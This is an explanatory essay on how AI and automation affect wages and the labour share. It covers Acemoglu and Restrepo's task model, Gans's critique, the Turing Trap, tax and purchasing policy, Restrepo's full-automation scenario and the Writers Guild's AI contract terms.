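If an agent pays the small firm's bills, the owner can still decide which supplier to pay first, but the value of the bookkeeper's work may change. The agent takes over some of her tasks, though it may also make the firm productive enough to pay her more for the tasks she keeps. Economists compare these effects by treating a job, or a whole economy, as a list of tasks and asking who does each one.

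### A simple model of tasks and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this approach to explain how technology both takes work from people and creates work for them. In the simplest version, every task accounts for an equal share of the value of total output, Y. Machines do a share I of the tasks and workers do the rest. The owners of the machines receive I × Y, and the L workers split what is left, so the wage is

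(1 − I)Y / L

The labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to workers, is 1 − I.

Suppose 100 workers and their machines produce $20,000 worth of goods a day, and the machines do 40 percent of the tasks. The workers receive 60 percent of the income, or $120 each. Then the machines take over another tenth of the tasks, so I, their share of the tasks, rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The labour share of income falls to 50 percent whatever happens to output. If output doesn't change, the wage falls to $100, and if output grows by 10 percent, the wage falls to $110. Output has to grow by 20 percent, to $24,000, to keep the wage at $120, and only growth beyond that raises it.

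Output grows more when the machines save more money. In this model, a self-checkout till that costs almost as much as a cashier reduces the labour share as much as a very cheap till would, but adds very little to output. So workers may have most reason to fear automation that performs only slightly better than they do.

New tasks can reverse the shift. Suppose the economy has 100 tasks and machines now do 50 of them. A new technology adds 25 tasks that only people can do. People then do 75 tasks out of 125, and the labour share is back at 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the gain from new tasks the reinstatement effect. They conclude that new tasks always raise the labour share and the demand for labour, but this is true only if people do the new tasks. If machines did all 25 from the start, the labour share would fall to 40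 percent.

### What history adds to the model

The labour share in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent to 46 percent between 1981 and 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, who link the decline to automation. The value of output per worker therefore had to grow by about 61 percent to keep average pay unchanged. Across the whole US economy, the labour share fell from 58 percent to 52 percent.

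However, the US labour share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even though factories were automating. It is also higher in rich countries than in poor ones, which have far fewer machines. In 2020 it was 60.5 percent in North America and 43.4 percent in North Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks are by far the biggest reason that automation hasn't driven the share towards zero. More than six in ten Americans working in 2018 had an occupational specialty that didn't exist in 1940.

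New tasks may come too late for the people who need them, or go to other people. When machines first made yarn cheap in Britain, there was more work for weavers. Then factories automated weaving as well, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Wages in Britain eventually recovered, helped by new work on the railways and in offices, but too late for weavers who had already lost their living. The United States had a milder version of the same problem after 1980. Automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

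Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 than in earlier ones. They found that displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened, and productivity grew more slowly, all of which hurt workers in their model.

### Five kinds of technology

A model with a single wage can't explain why a machine helps some workers and hurts others. To explain this, Acemoglu and colleagues look at expertise, which they define as know-how for a specific task. Expertise earns a premium only if someone needs it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guard earns around $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of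 hours of practice.

A machine can lower someone's pay without taking her job, by making her expertise unnecessary or common. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and illustrate them mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
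| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for people already doing the work | Could rise or fall |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Better tools don't always raise pay, because prices can fall. Suppose an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $3 a metre and earns $300. A better cable stripper lets her install 200 metres, but her competitors buy one too, and the price drops to $1.25 a metre. She now earns $250 a day.

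Automation harms workers more when it takes over the expertise they are paid for. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time on typing and editing. In 2023 they went on strike, partly because AI threatened to do the storytelling itself.

The pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen, has mixed effects on workers. Before it existed, one person drew the patient's blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the results. Now a medical technician can get a reading in seconds. The technician has become more valuable, but the people the technician replaced are worse off unless they can move to harder work.

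Fibre-optic cables, by contrast, created new work for electricians, who had to learn how to plan, install and maintain more complicated wiring in buildings. Because this expertise was new, nobody lost a premium when others acquired it. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues call task-creating technology the only kind that is unambiguously "pro-worker".

The same test applies to their three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics. The first, a hard hat that tells an untrained person what to do, fails because it makes a mechanic's training worthless. The second, an assistant that helps a qualified mechanic with a diagnosis, does better because it lets her handle rare faults that she couldn't before. But it also lets beginners do work that only experienced mechanics could do, so the veterans face more competition. The third, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It gives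 them simulated repairs to practise on and then advises them on the job. It passes because the trainees have hardly any existing spacecraft mechanics to compete with.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are rare. Even this one won't last, because in a few years the trainees will be the established workers, and an improved Liftoff will bring in competitors for them. New jobs also count for little under this test if they are easy to learn. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues classify them as closer to "more work" than "new work". That fairly explains the low pay, but someone who was unemployed before Amazon hired her might reasonably think the technology was good for workers.

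### Whether scarcity is good for workers

Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. Acemoglu and colleagues want technology to expand what workers can do and also to make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and it becomes less scarce when more people have it. Gans, a professor, points out that teaching has this effect. Literacy earned a large premium when few people could read and write, but not much of one after schools taught everyone. By the logic of the five categories, universal education has an ambiguous effect on workers, and Gans doubts that even Acemoglu and colleagues believe that.

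They can reply that they never claim levelling is bad, only that some workers lose from it, and that they say a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. This keeps the definition consistent but makes it less useful. If a technology can fail the test by hurting a few scribes while helping millions of people learn to read, a government also needs to know how many people gain and by how much.

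Schooling still differs from an AI tool in that workers can take a skill they learned, such as reading, to their next job. A technician who can diagnose a fault only with her employer's software loses that ability when she leaves, and she may also lose the job when the next version can diagnose faults without her.

Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which category a technology belongs to. An AI teaching aid might free teachers to help the pupils who need them most, and schools might then hire more teachers. The same aid might let people with less training teach. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has an AI assistant that reportedly halves the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on its effect on wages. Gans would rather start with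 what the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution, than try to pick good technologies.

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automating one worker's task can augment another worker. Their best example is taxi driving in London. Most drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Navigation apps now give everyone directions for free, so the trained drivers have lost their advantage, but many people who can drive but don't know the streets can now do the job.

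One model has two tasks that are useless without each other: driving, which anyone can do, and navigating, which only trained people can do well. Suppose there are 100 trained drivers and 200 untrained people who earn £30 an hour doing something else. A trained driver spends half her time navigating and half driving, and brings in £50 an hour. She earns between £30 and £50 of that, depending on how well she bargains. If software takes over the navigation, every driver can spend the whole hour driving and bring in £70, which leaves £42 after paying £28 for the software.

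If firms compete for drivers, all 300 people can earn £42 an hour. Trained drivers, who used to earn £50, lose £8 an hour, while untrained people gain £12. The group's combined pay rises from £11,000 to £12,600 an hour and is shared more equally. Most of the workers are better off, even though the engineer set out to replace a human skill.

The result depends on how many people lacked the skill. In Acemoglu's earlier version of the model, every worker was trained. With the same numbers, firms using the software would have only £42 an hour left to pay people who used to bring in £50. Firms wouldn't adopt it, but threatening to could still push wages down. Agrawal and colleagues think their own assumption fits AI better. They cite a 2019 study by Webb, who found that the verbs most common in machine-learning patents, such as "predict", "detect" and "classify", are also common in descriptions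 of what well-paid workers do.

The model's assumptions about the market are more favourable to workers. The price of a ride stays the same even when there are three times as many drivers, and drivers keep everything left after paying for the software. If fares fell, or if there were far more potential drivers than passengers needed, pay could stay close to £30.

Evidence from the United States supports part of each side's case. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. They think Uber and Lyft probably explain both changes. Both sides agree that existing drivers lost out and that many new ones entered the trade. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the opportunity for new drivers, while Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call the change pro-worker.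 To tell whether workers gained overall, we would need to know what the new drivers would have earned otherwise, which average earnings for taxi drivers don't show.

The new drivers' gain also lasts only as long as cars need drivers. Navigation software automated the scarce skill of finding routes and left people the common skill of driving, but driverless taxis automate driving too.

### What the studies show so far

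A study of customer support by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is probably the best-known evidence on AI in a real workplace. A company gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reports that the assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices. It did this by giving beginners some of the know-how of experienced agents, which makes it an expertise-levelling technology.

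A 14 percent gain in productivity could lead to better service, lower prices or fewer agents. If the number of customers with problems stayed the same, the company would need about 12 percent fewer hours of work. An experienced agent might also find it harder to ask for a raise when a beginner using the assistant can do much of her work.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. Espinal Maya describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When tasks were within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more of them, and the quality of their work was 40 percent higher. On tasks beyond its abilities, their performance fell by 19 percentage points. In another experiment, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, but mostly by writing the rough draft for them. These experiments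 used systems that are now several generations old, so the set of tasks AI can do has changed since.

In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI helps novices most, we might have expected firms to hire more young workers instead.

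This doesn't contradict the customer-support study. AI could make each novice more productive and also let a firm manage with fewer of them, particularly if experienced workers can give the AI the routine tasks that used to go to juniors. Some of the 19 percent gap could come from growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs.

Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many people can do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to someone who knows the job, so firms whose staff work from home may have become reluctant to hire them, regardless of AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare jobs equally exposed to AI that differ in how much people work from home. If the gap were just as large in jobs where everyone comes to the office, AI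 would be the more likely cause.

AI has taken over more work in software than in any other field, so an increase in output should be easier to find there. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

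The other tasks in a software project probably explain much of the difference between the increase in code and the increase in releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what users complain about. If writing code had been 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would increase releases by about 30 percent. This is only a rough calculation, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But it shows how a machine can be very good at one task and change the final output much less.

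The flat downloads matter for wages because, in the task model, Y is the value of what people buy, and code nobody uses adds nothing to it. A programmer whose employer produces three times as much code but sells no more software has no reason to expect a raise. For now, the tasks that AI hasn't sped up may be what makes her worth employing.

### If machines could do every task

In the simple model, the labour share goes to zero as machines take over the last tasks. The wage is harder to predict, because workers get a shrinking share of output that may be growing enormously. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to both. Restrepo is a Yale economist who co-wrote the 2019 paper on new tasks and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, including physical work through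 machines they control, and that the supply of computing power, or compute, will keep growing without limit. He doesn't predict when this will happen.

Being able to automate everything doesn't make human work worthless, because compute costs money. Suppose a computer needs α units of compute to do what a person does in an hour, and one more unit of compute adds A to the economy's output. Employing the person saves α units of compute, which can then produce something else. Her hourly wage is therefore

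A × α

An employer wouldn't pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, and competition between employers stops them from paying less. People earn the most by doing whatever would take a computer the most compute.

In the long run A settles at a fixed value, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow. If everyone's work together is equivalent to H units of compute, and the economy also has Q units of actual compute, the labour share is

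H / (Q + H)

Say H is 100. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 900, they receive 10 percent, and when it reaches 9,900, they receive 1 percent. Output is fifty times higher in the last case than in the first, but total wages are the same. Nearly all the income then goes to whoever owns the computers, which may also affect how much political power everyone else has.

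Some jobs might remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level without holding growth back. Energy is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, but they may leave some supplementary work to people. A hotel receptionist could then keep her job, but her wage would not keep rising, because the hotel would replace her if she cost more than the compute needed to do her work.

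One objection is that people sometimes want a human being. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor. That is a good answer for medicine, but a weaker one for things people value because a person does them. Robots that played perfect football probably wouldn't replace the World Cup. If customers insist on a person, no amount of compute can replace one, and the limit on wages disappears. If people always spent a tenth of their income on things they wanted a person to do, the labour share could settle at around 10 percent instead of zero.

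An essay in Persuasion makes a broader case for optimism. It argues that however many tasks machines take over, people will think of new things to want and look for new ways to combine their abilities with machines to get them. The steam engine began as a cheaper way to pump water from mines and eventually created whole industries. But new wants don't necessarily create work for people. The steam engine created jobs because it couldn't do most of the work in the industries it made possible. If computers could do everything, they could do the new tasks too.

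Restrepo shows that even if labour's share of income falls towards zero, total wages would be at least as high as before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A representative group of workers could set up a town without AI, produce goods the way people do now, and earn what they earned before. In a competitive economy, workers as a whole therefore can't earn less than that outside the town.

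Individual workers can still lose a lot. Someone with a rare skill earns a premium while computers can't do her work, and she loses it once they can do all of her tasks. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually, because firms automate a task only when they can spare the compute. If compute is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate the task, her wage can drop as soon as someone works it out.

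The town without AI would also need land and energy. If companies that run computers can pay more for both, the town may not be able to afford them, and the guarantee would fail. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of energy and even land. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that doesn't help someone who owns no land.

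People who expect there will always be jobs often appeal to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the computer could draft two contracts, but the person could draft only half of one. So it makes sense for her to cook, even though the computer cooks 25 times as fast.

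However, her hour of cooking saves only 0.04 units of compute. If a unit costs $10 an hour, nobody will pay her more than 40 cents. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that only people will cook. If only people cooked, the number of meals would stay the same while everything else became more plentiful, so it would soon be worth using computers to cook too, and the cost of using them would set the price of a meal. Even the 40 cents assumes that employing her has no other costs. If supervising her cost 50 cents an hour, nobody would hire her.

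The price of a meal would fall along with her wage. The computer's cooking costs 20 cents a meal, so an hour's work would always pay for the cooking of two meals. But if a data centre would pay $20 a day for the land under her home, she would have to work 50 hours to pay for each day she lived there.

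## Why firms and developers may favour replacement, and what policy could change

In Restrepo's model, firms hand a task to a computer only when that raises the economy's output. Real firms automate when it raises their own profit, and that doesn't always raise output. Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and others think companies therefore replace people more often than they should, and they want governments to change the incentives. Gans thinks they haven't shown what is wrong with the incentives.

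### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson starts from the bargaining power workers get from what they know. If a factory relies on an engineer who knows why a certain machine keeps jamming, she can ask for good pay and expect managers to listen to her, but only until software can diagnose the jams. Economists have found more generally that when a contract can't cover every situation, the person who controls something indispensable gets more of the income and more say in decisions.

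When AI replaces workers, the gains go to the software's owners, who can spend some of them on politics. Workers would like to change the rules, but threatening to stop working no longer gives them leverage. The arrangement lasts because the owners, who could change the rules, have no reason to.

Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists told governments to open their markets and use some of the gains to compensate the workers and regions that lost out. Brynjolfsson says the winners gained power and went back on the agreement to compensate the losers. But he also says the resulting anger led to tariffs, so the losers evidently kept enough political power to change the rules, though not in the way economists wanted.

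Researchers, managers and governments each have their own reasons to prefer automation, so nobody has to plan the push towards it. For example, a professor looking for a thesis topic that is new, useful and achievable can choose a skill people already have, since people are proof that it can be done. Brynjolfsson thinks such projects are often harder and less valuable than building machines to do what people can't, such as detecting X-rays or searching billions of web pages.

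Managers like automation because labour is the biggest cost in almost every company, and they can cut it without finding new customers. A machine that takes over one task is also easy to test, and investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson imagines Jeff Bezos putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. This would have saved a little money, but Amazon did much better by changing how people find and buy books. Simon Johnson, who co-wrote the pro-worker AI paper, told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" and takes little imagination.

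Governments encourage automation through taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages.

Managers' lack of imagination is the weakest of these reasons to expect lasting harm. If companies could earn more by making their staff more capable, an ambitious competitor should eventually do so and take their customers, as Amazon took customers from bookshops. To show that the market will keep getting this wrong, we need to explain why competition doesn't correct it.

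### When automation raises profit and lowers output

Acemoglu and colleagues offer one reason firms may favour replacement. Firms often pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. For example, workers who make a hit product can insist on a share of the profit as long as the firm can't do without them. If the firm replaces them with a machine, it keeps that share, which can make replacement worthwhile even when the machine is less efficient.

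Suppose a technician earns $120,000 a year, and in her next-best job she would produce and earn $60,000. A machine that does the same work costs $70,000 a year to build and run. If the firm replaces her, it gains $50,000 and she loses $60,000, so together they are $10,000 worse off. Total output falls by the same amount, because the economy uses $70,000 of labour and materials to free a worker who produces $60,000 of something else. In general, the firm gains whenever the machine costs less than the worker's wage, but the economy gains only if the machine costs less than what the worker would produce elsewhere.

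She could prevent the loss by offering to stay for $65,000. The firm would save more than it would with the machine, and she would earn more than she could elsewhere. So automation lowers output only when pay can't fall, perhaps because a union contract fixes it or managers expect a pay cut to hurt morale. But if her pay can fall, she loses nearly half of it even though the firm never buys the machine, which is the first step of the Turing Trap at the scale of a single job.

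Acemoglu and colleagues cite 2026 research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that firms aim automation at tasks where workers are paid well above what they could earn elsewhere, and that this reduces those workers' earnings. They add that managers in a long conflict with a union may automate partly to weaken it.

Surveillance can also transfer money from workers to firms. A manager who can watch employees constantly has less reason to motivate them with generous pay. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, has used AI in Colombia to analyse video from cameras in employees' homes and send managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk or looking at a phone.

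Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies have learned to build and sell automation software, and a new kind of product might compete with what they already sell. Start-ups tend to make similar products because they build on those companies' systems and often hope to be bought by one of them. Acemoglu and colleagues also think the field's ideal of AGI influences what researchers try to build and what funders pay for. For example, someone who expects AGI within three years has little reason to spend five years building an assistant for electricians.

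Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there may be no market failure, because pro-worker AI might be too difficult to build or less profitable. If the people who expect AGI soon are right, it would make sense for companies to neglect the electrician's assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt both explanations. But their evidence that the market produces too little pro-worker AI is mostly anecdotal, and they say no authoritative estimates exist.

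### Which harms the market leaves out

Gans asks whether the market leaves some cost unpriced, and he finds no such cost behind the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. He calls those policies a "laundry list". He thinks building AI expertise in government and encouraging competition may both be good ideas, but that neither follows from any demonstrated bias against a particular kind of AI.

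The technician's lost rent comes closest to meeting Gans's test. The firm ignores a specific cost, the $60,000 she loses, and economists can estimate such costs by comparing people's pay before and after they change jobs. Gans could fairly reply that her high wage was a distortion. It may have led the firm to hire too few technicians, and customers might benefit if a machine lowered the price.

Training also meets the test. A company that pays to train an engineer may lose her to a competitor, which then benefits from the training without paying for it. A company that buys software doesn't face this risk. Companies therefore spend too little on training and have an extra reason to buy machines. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that each dollar spent on machine learning may require nine dollars of spending on skills and other intangible human capital, so the problem could be large.

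Brynjolfsson also points out that when people lose their jobs, addiction and crime can spread through a whole town, and the employer doesn't pay for this harm. But the harm occurs whether a factory closes because of robots, imports or bad management. It is a reason to help the town or make layoffs more expensive, and has little to do with AI in particular.

Developers' habits and their belief in AGI are not market failures by themselves. A company with a mistaken belief mostly harms itself and leaves an opening for competitors. A market failure would exist if research on AI assistants produced ideas that every competitor could copy for free, because companies would then invest too little in it. This is plausible, but it is also plausible for research on automation.

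### Taxing workers and software equally

The tax system can distort prices even if markets work perfectly. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that US taxes took about 25.5 percent of what a firm spent on employing someone. Taxes on the return from software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. About half the decline came from rules that let firms deduct more of a machine's cost soon after buying it.

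In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4 percent, but the overall benefit would be much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38 percent increase in consumption.

If those rates were politically impossible, they would add a tax of about 10 percent on machines used for tasks that people do relatively well. Firms would then automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent. They reason that when a machine is barely cheaper than a person, society loses very little by keeping the person.

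Since then, Congress has cut taxes on software and equipment further. The 2025 tax act permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of both in the year they buy them. The table shows the effect on corporate investments financed with a typical mix of debt and shareholders' money, as calculated in the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Its method differs from the 2020 paper's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

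| Investment | Tax rate under the earlier 2025 rules | Tax rate after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Training specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The last row supports the other side. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, also published by the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), points out that firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them. Michel therefore sees immediate deductions for software as equal treatment rather than a subsidy. The only important difference left is the employer's payroll tax, and most economists think workers bear it through lower pay, so it doesn't make them more expensive to hire. Michel also says that corporate profits face a combined top rate of about 40 percent once shareholders' own taxes are included, roughly the same as the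 top rate on wages.

Michel is right about the deductions, but the 40 percent figure is less relevant to automation. It applies to large profits, whereas a firm choosing between a person and a machine is often considering an investment that barely pays for itself. The tax on such investments is now close to zero. Michel thinks it should be that low, because people save out of wages they have already paid tax on.

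A bigger problem with the tax remedy is that it might not change many decisions. A tax on capital applies only to the return on an investment, which is a small part of what software costs. Suppose a $100 program loses $25 of its value each year and its investors need to earn $4 after tax. The program costs about $29.20 a year if the return is taxed at 5 percent and about $30.30 if it is taxed at 25 percent. Few firms would keep a $60,000 employee because of a 4 percent increase in the cost of the software that could replace her. The Congressional Research Service likewise estimated that the deductions in the 2025 act lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent and would raise investment by 1.4 percent.

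Cutting taxes on labour could do more, since they apply to the whole wage. But if pay rises by as much as the tax falls, workers will be better off and firms will have the same incentive to automate as before.

The US government has a fiscal reason to care whether income from AI goes to workers or to capital. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, projected that rapid growth from AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, but that the gain would be smaller if most of the new income went to capital. This is because, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) explains, the top federal income tax rate is 37 percent on wages but 21 percent on corporate income.

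Some people would tax AI directly. Michel quotes Johnson calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Michel objects that AI is becoming an input to almost everything, so the tax would add costs at each stage of production and raise prices in ways nobody could see. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* also concludes that taxing capital income more effectively would probably work better than a special tax on AI. That seems right if the aim is revenue, because a tax on computing power would apply equally to a program that replaces a nurse and one that helps her.

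### Purchasing, research and competition

Governments can also use their spending to create demand for AI that complements people. In 2023 the United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care, and public insurance programmes paid 43 percent of it. Public money also pays for 92 percent of school education. Acemoglu and colleagues think officials could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy products that meet those goals, and have public insurance pay for more treatment by nurse practitioners who use such tools. Developers who now see only customers trying to cut costs would then have a very large customer for AI that supports workers.

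Government can spread a technology quickly. In 2009 about 10 percent of US hospitals had electronic health records. A federal law that year introduced payments for hospitals that adopted them and penalties for those that didn't, and within a decade nearly all hospitals had electronic records. But this doesn't show that a technology government promotes will be good for the staff who use it. A public hospital with a tight budget may be as keen to save on wages as a private one.

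Officials would also have to know what they were buying, so Acemoglu and colleagues propose a central AI team to advise other agencies. The US Patent and Trademark Office has introduced AI search tools that find related documents in seconds instead of hours. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of its examiners had used at least one. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tools pro-worker because they assume examiners will spend the time they save on deeper comparisons. If managers give examiners more applications instead, the office may need fewer of them.

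Research grants would address the problem of ideas that competitors can copy. Acemoglu and colleagues want the government to fund research on how to design AI that improves people's decisions and helps them learn. Federal agencies spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is "surely enough money to move the needle". But one optimistic projection that Michel cites puts total spending on AI next year at $1.4 trillion, nearly 500 times as much. Still, experiments on how people work with AI cost far less than training a leading model, and the AutoAnalysis review found that too few of them also test the AI alone.

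Acemoglu and colleagues would award some of the money as prizes, so that officials don't have to choose the winners in advance. China similarly subsidises many competing firms and lets most of them fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that US politicians could tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

They also want stricter control of mergers, so that a start-up with a different idea can grow instead of selling itself to a large AI company. This would help if the large companies are the obstacle. But if customers mostly want to cut their wage bills, more competition among AI companies will give them cheaper automation. Competition policy is therefore more useful when combined with measures that change what customers want.

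### Who owns what a worker knows

Companies increasingly train AI on records of how their own employees work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, yet workers now do this without being asked or paid. AI companies also collect the work of writers, artists and translators from the internet. If workers had legal rights over these records and works, companies would have to pay for expertise they now get for free. This case meets Gans's test fairly well, because companies use something valuable without paying the people who made it.

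But a right that each worker exercises alone may be worth very little. Suppose an AI company needs the records of 50 aircraft mechanics out of 1,000, and the finished system will cost every mechanic $20,000 a year. Each mechanic knows that if she refuses, the company can easily find someone else, and she will lose the $20,000 anyway. So she might as well sell her records for $500. The company could get all the records it needs for $25,000, and the mechanics would together lose $20 million a year. They could demand much more, or refuse altogether, only if they bargained as a group.

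Another problem with copyright is that the owner is often not the person who did the work. A film studio usually owns the scripts it commissions, so stronger copyright would let the studio charge AI companies and keep the money.

### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, has dealt with both problems by bargaining. Its 2023 strike lasted nearly five months. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 percent of those who voted approved the contract that followed.

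Under that contract, nothing that AI produces counts as a writer's work or as source material. Writers usually earn less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule a studio could generate a bad draft with a chatbot and pay a writer the lower fee to fix it. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. The guild also kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful or breaks the contract. Polygon reported that the contract also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, the teams that plan a television series.

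These terms remove the studio's reward for using AI merely to cut a writer's fee, and leave the writer free to use it where it helps. Nobody has to decide whether AI is good or bad for writers. In the technician example, this would be like letting the firm buy the machine but not use it to lower the technician's pay.

The guild enforces the contract by bringing claims before arbitrators, so someone first has to notice a violation. Underpayment should be easy to notice, since a writer knows what she earned, but undisclosed AI material is harder to detect because a producer could retype a chatbot's outline and present it as his own notes.

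The contract came up for renewal in 2026, and the two sides reached a deal after less than a month of negotiations (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The guild's main concern was its health fund, which was short of money. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the new contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must also notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (Writers Guild of America East, 2026, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*). It lasts until May 2030.

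The new clause is modest. The guild can ask for a discussion but can't veto a licence, and the summary includes no guaranteed payment. Still, the studios agreed to keep the earlier protections for another four years, so they evidently found they could make films and television with those protections in place.

The contract can't make anyone commission a script. According to the guild's summary, a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, and rules about how studios treat the writers they hire don't help a writer without a job. The contract also doesn't bind companies that never signed it, including any that make videos with AI and no writers.

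Few other workers could win similar terms. Screenwriters negotiate with most of the big studios at once, and a long strike hurt the studios because they needed new scripts. A bookkeeper at a small firm has no such bargaining power. Workers who do have it may lose it once AI can do their jobs, so they need to bargain before then. Acemoglu and colleagues want unions and other organisations to have a formal say in how employers introduce AI, and they suggest updating health and safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring.

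The last of their nine proposals is to loosen occupational licensing, so that a nurse practitioner with a good AI tool could do more of the work that only doctors may do now. This would help patients and nurses, but it would also make doctors' expertise less scarce, and Gans notes that doctors wouldn't consider the proposal pro-worker.

### Whether officials could tell the difference

Brynjolfsson agrees with Gans that officials probably can't tell in advance which technologies will complement people. Most technologies partly replace people and partly complement them, and the result depends on how employers use them. For example, delivery workers in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put workers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery company added a chatbot to its app that converted speech to text and text to speech. Hearing-impaired workers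 had been getting worse reviews than others, and the chatbot closed the gap. An official classifying the chatbot beforehand might well have said that it automated phone calls, but its main effect was to make these workers' other skills more valuable.

This objection rules out some remedies but doesn't apply to others. It is strongest against the automation tax in the 2020 paper, because the tax office would need a list of tasks that people do relatively well and would have to revise it whenever a new model came out. Equal tax rates, subsidies for training and bargaining rights don't need such a list. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives for this reason, and compares them to a carbon tax, which rewards any reduction in emissions, whatever the method.

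Public purchasing and research grants fall in between. A hospital can't know how a new tool will affect nursing over the next twenty years, but it can try the tool on a few wards, see whether nurses take on more difficult work, and stop paying for it if they don't.

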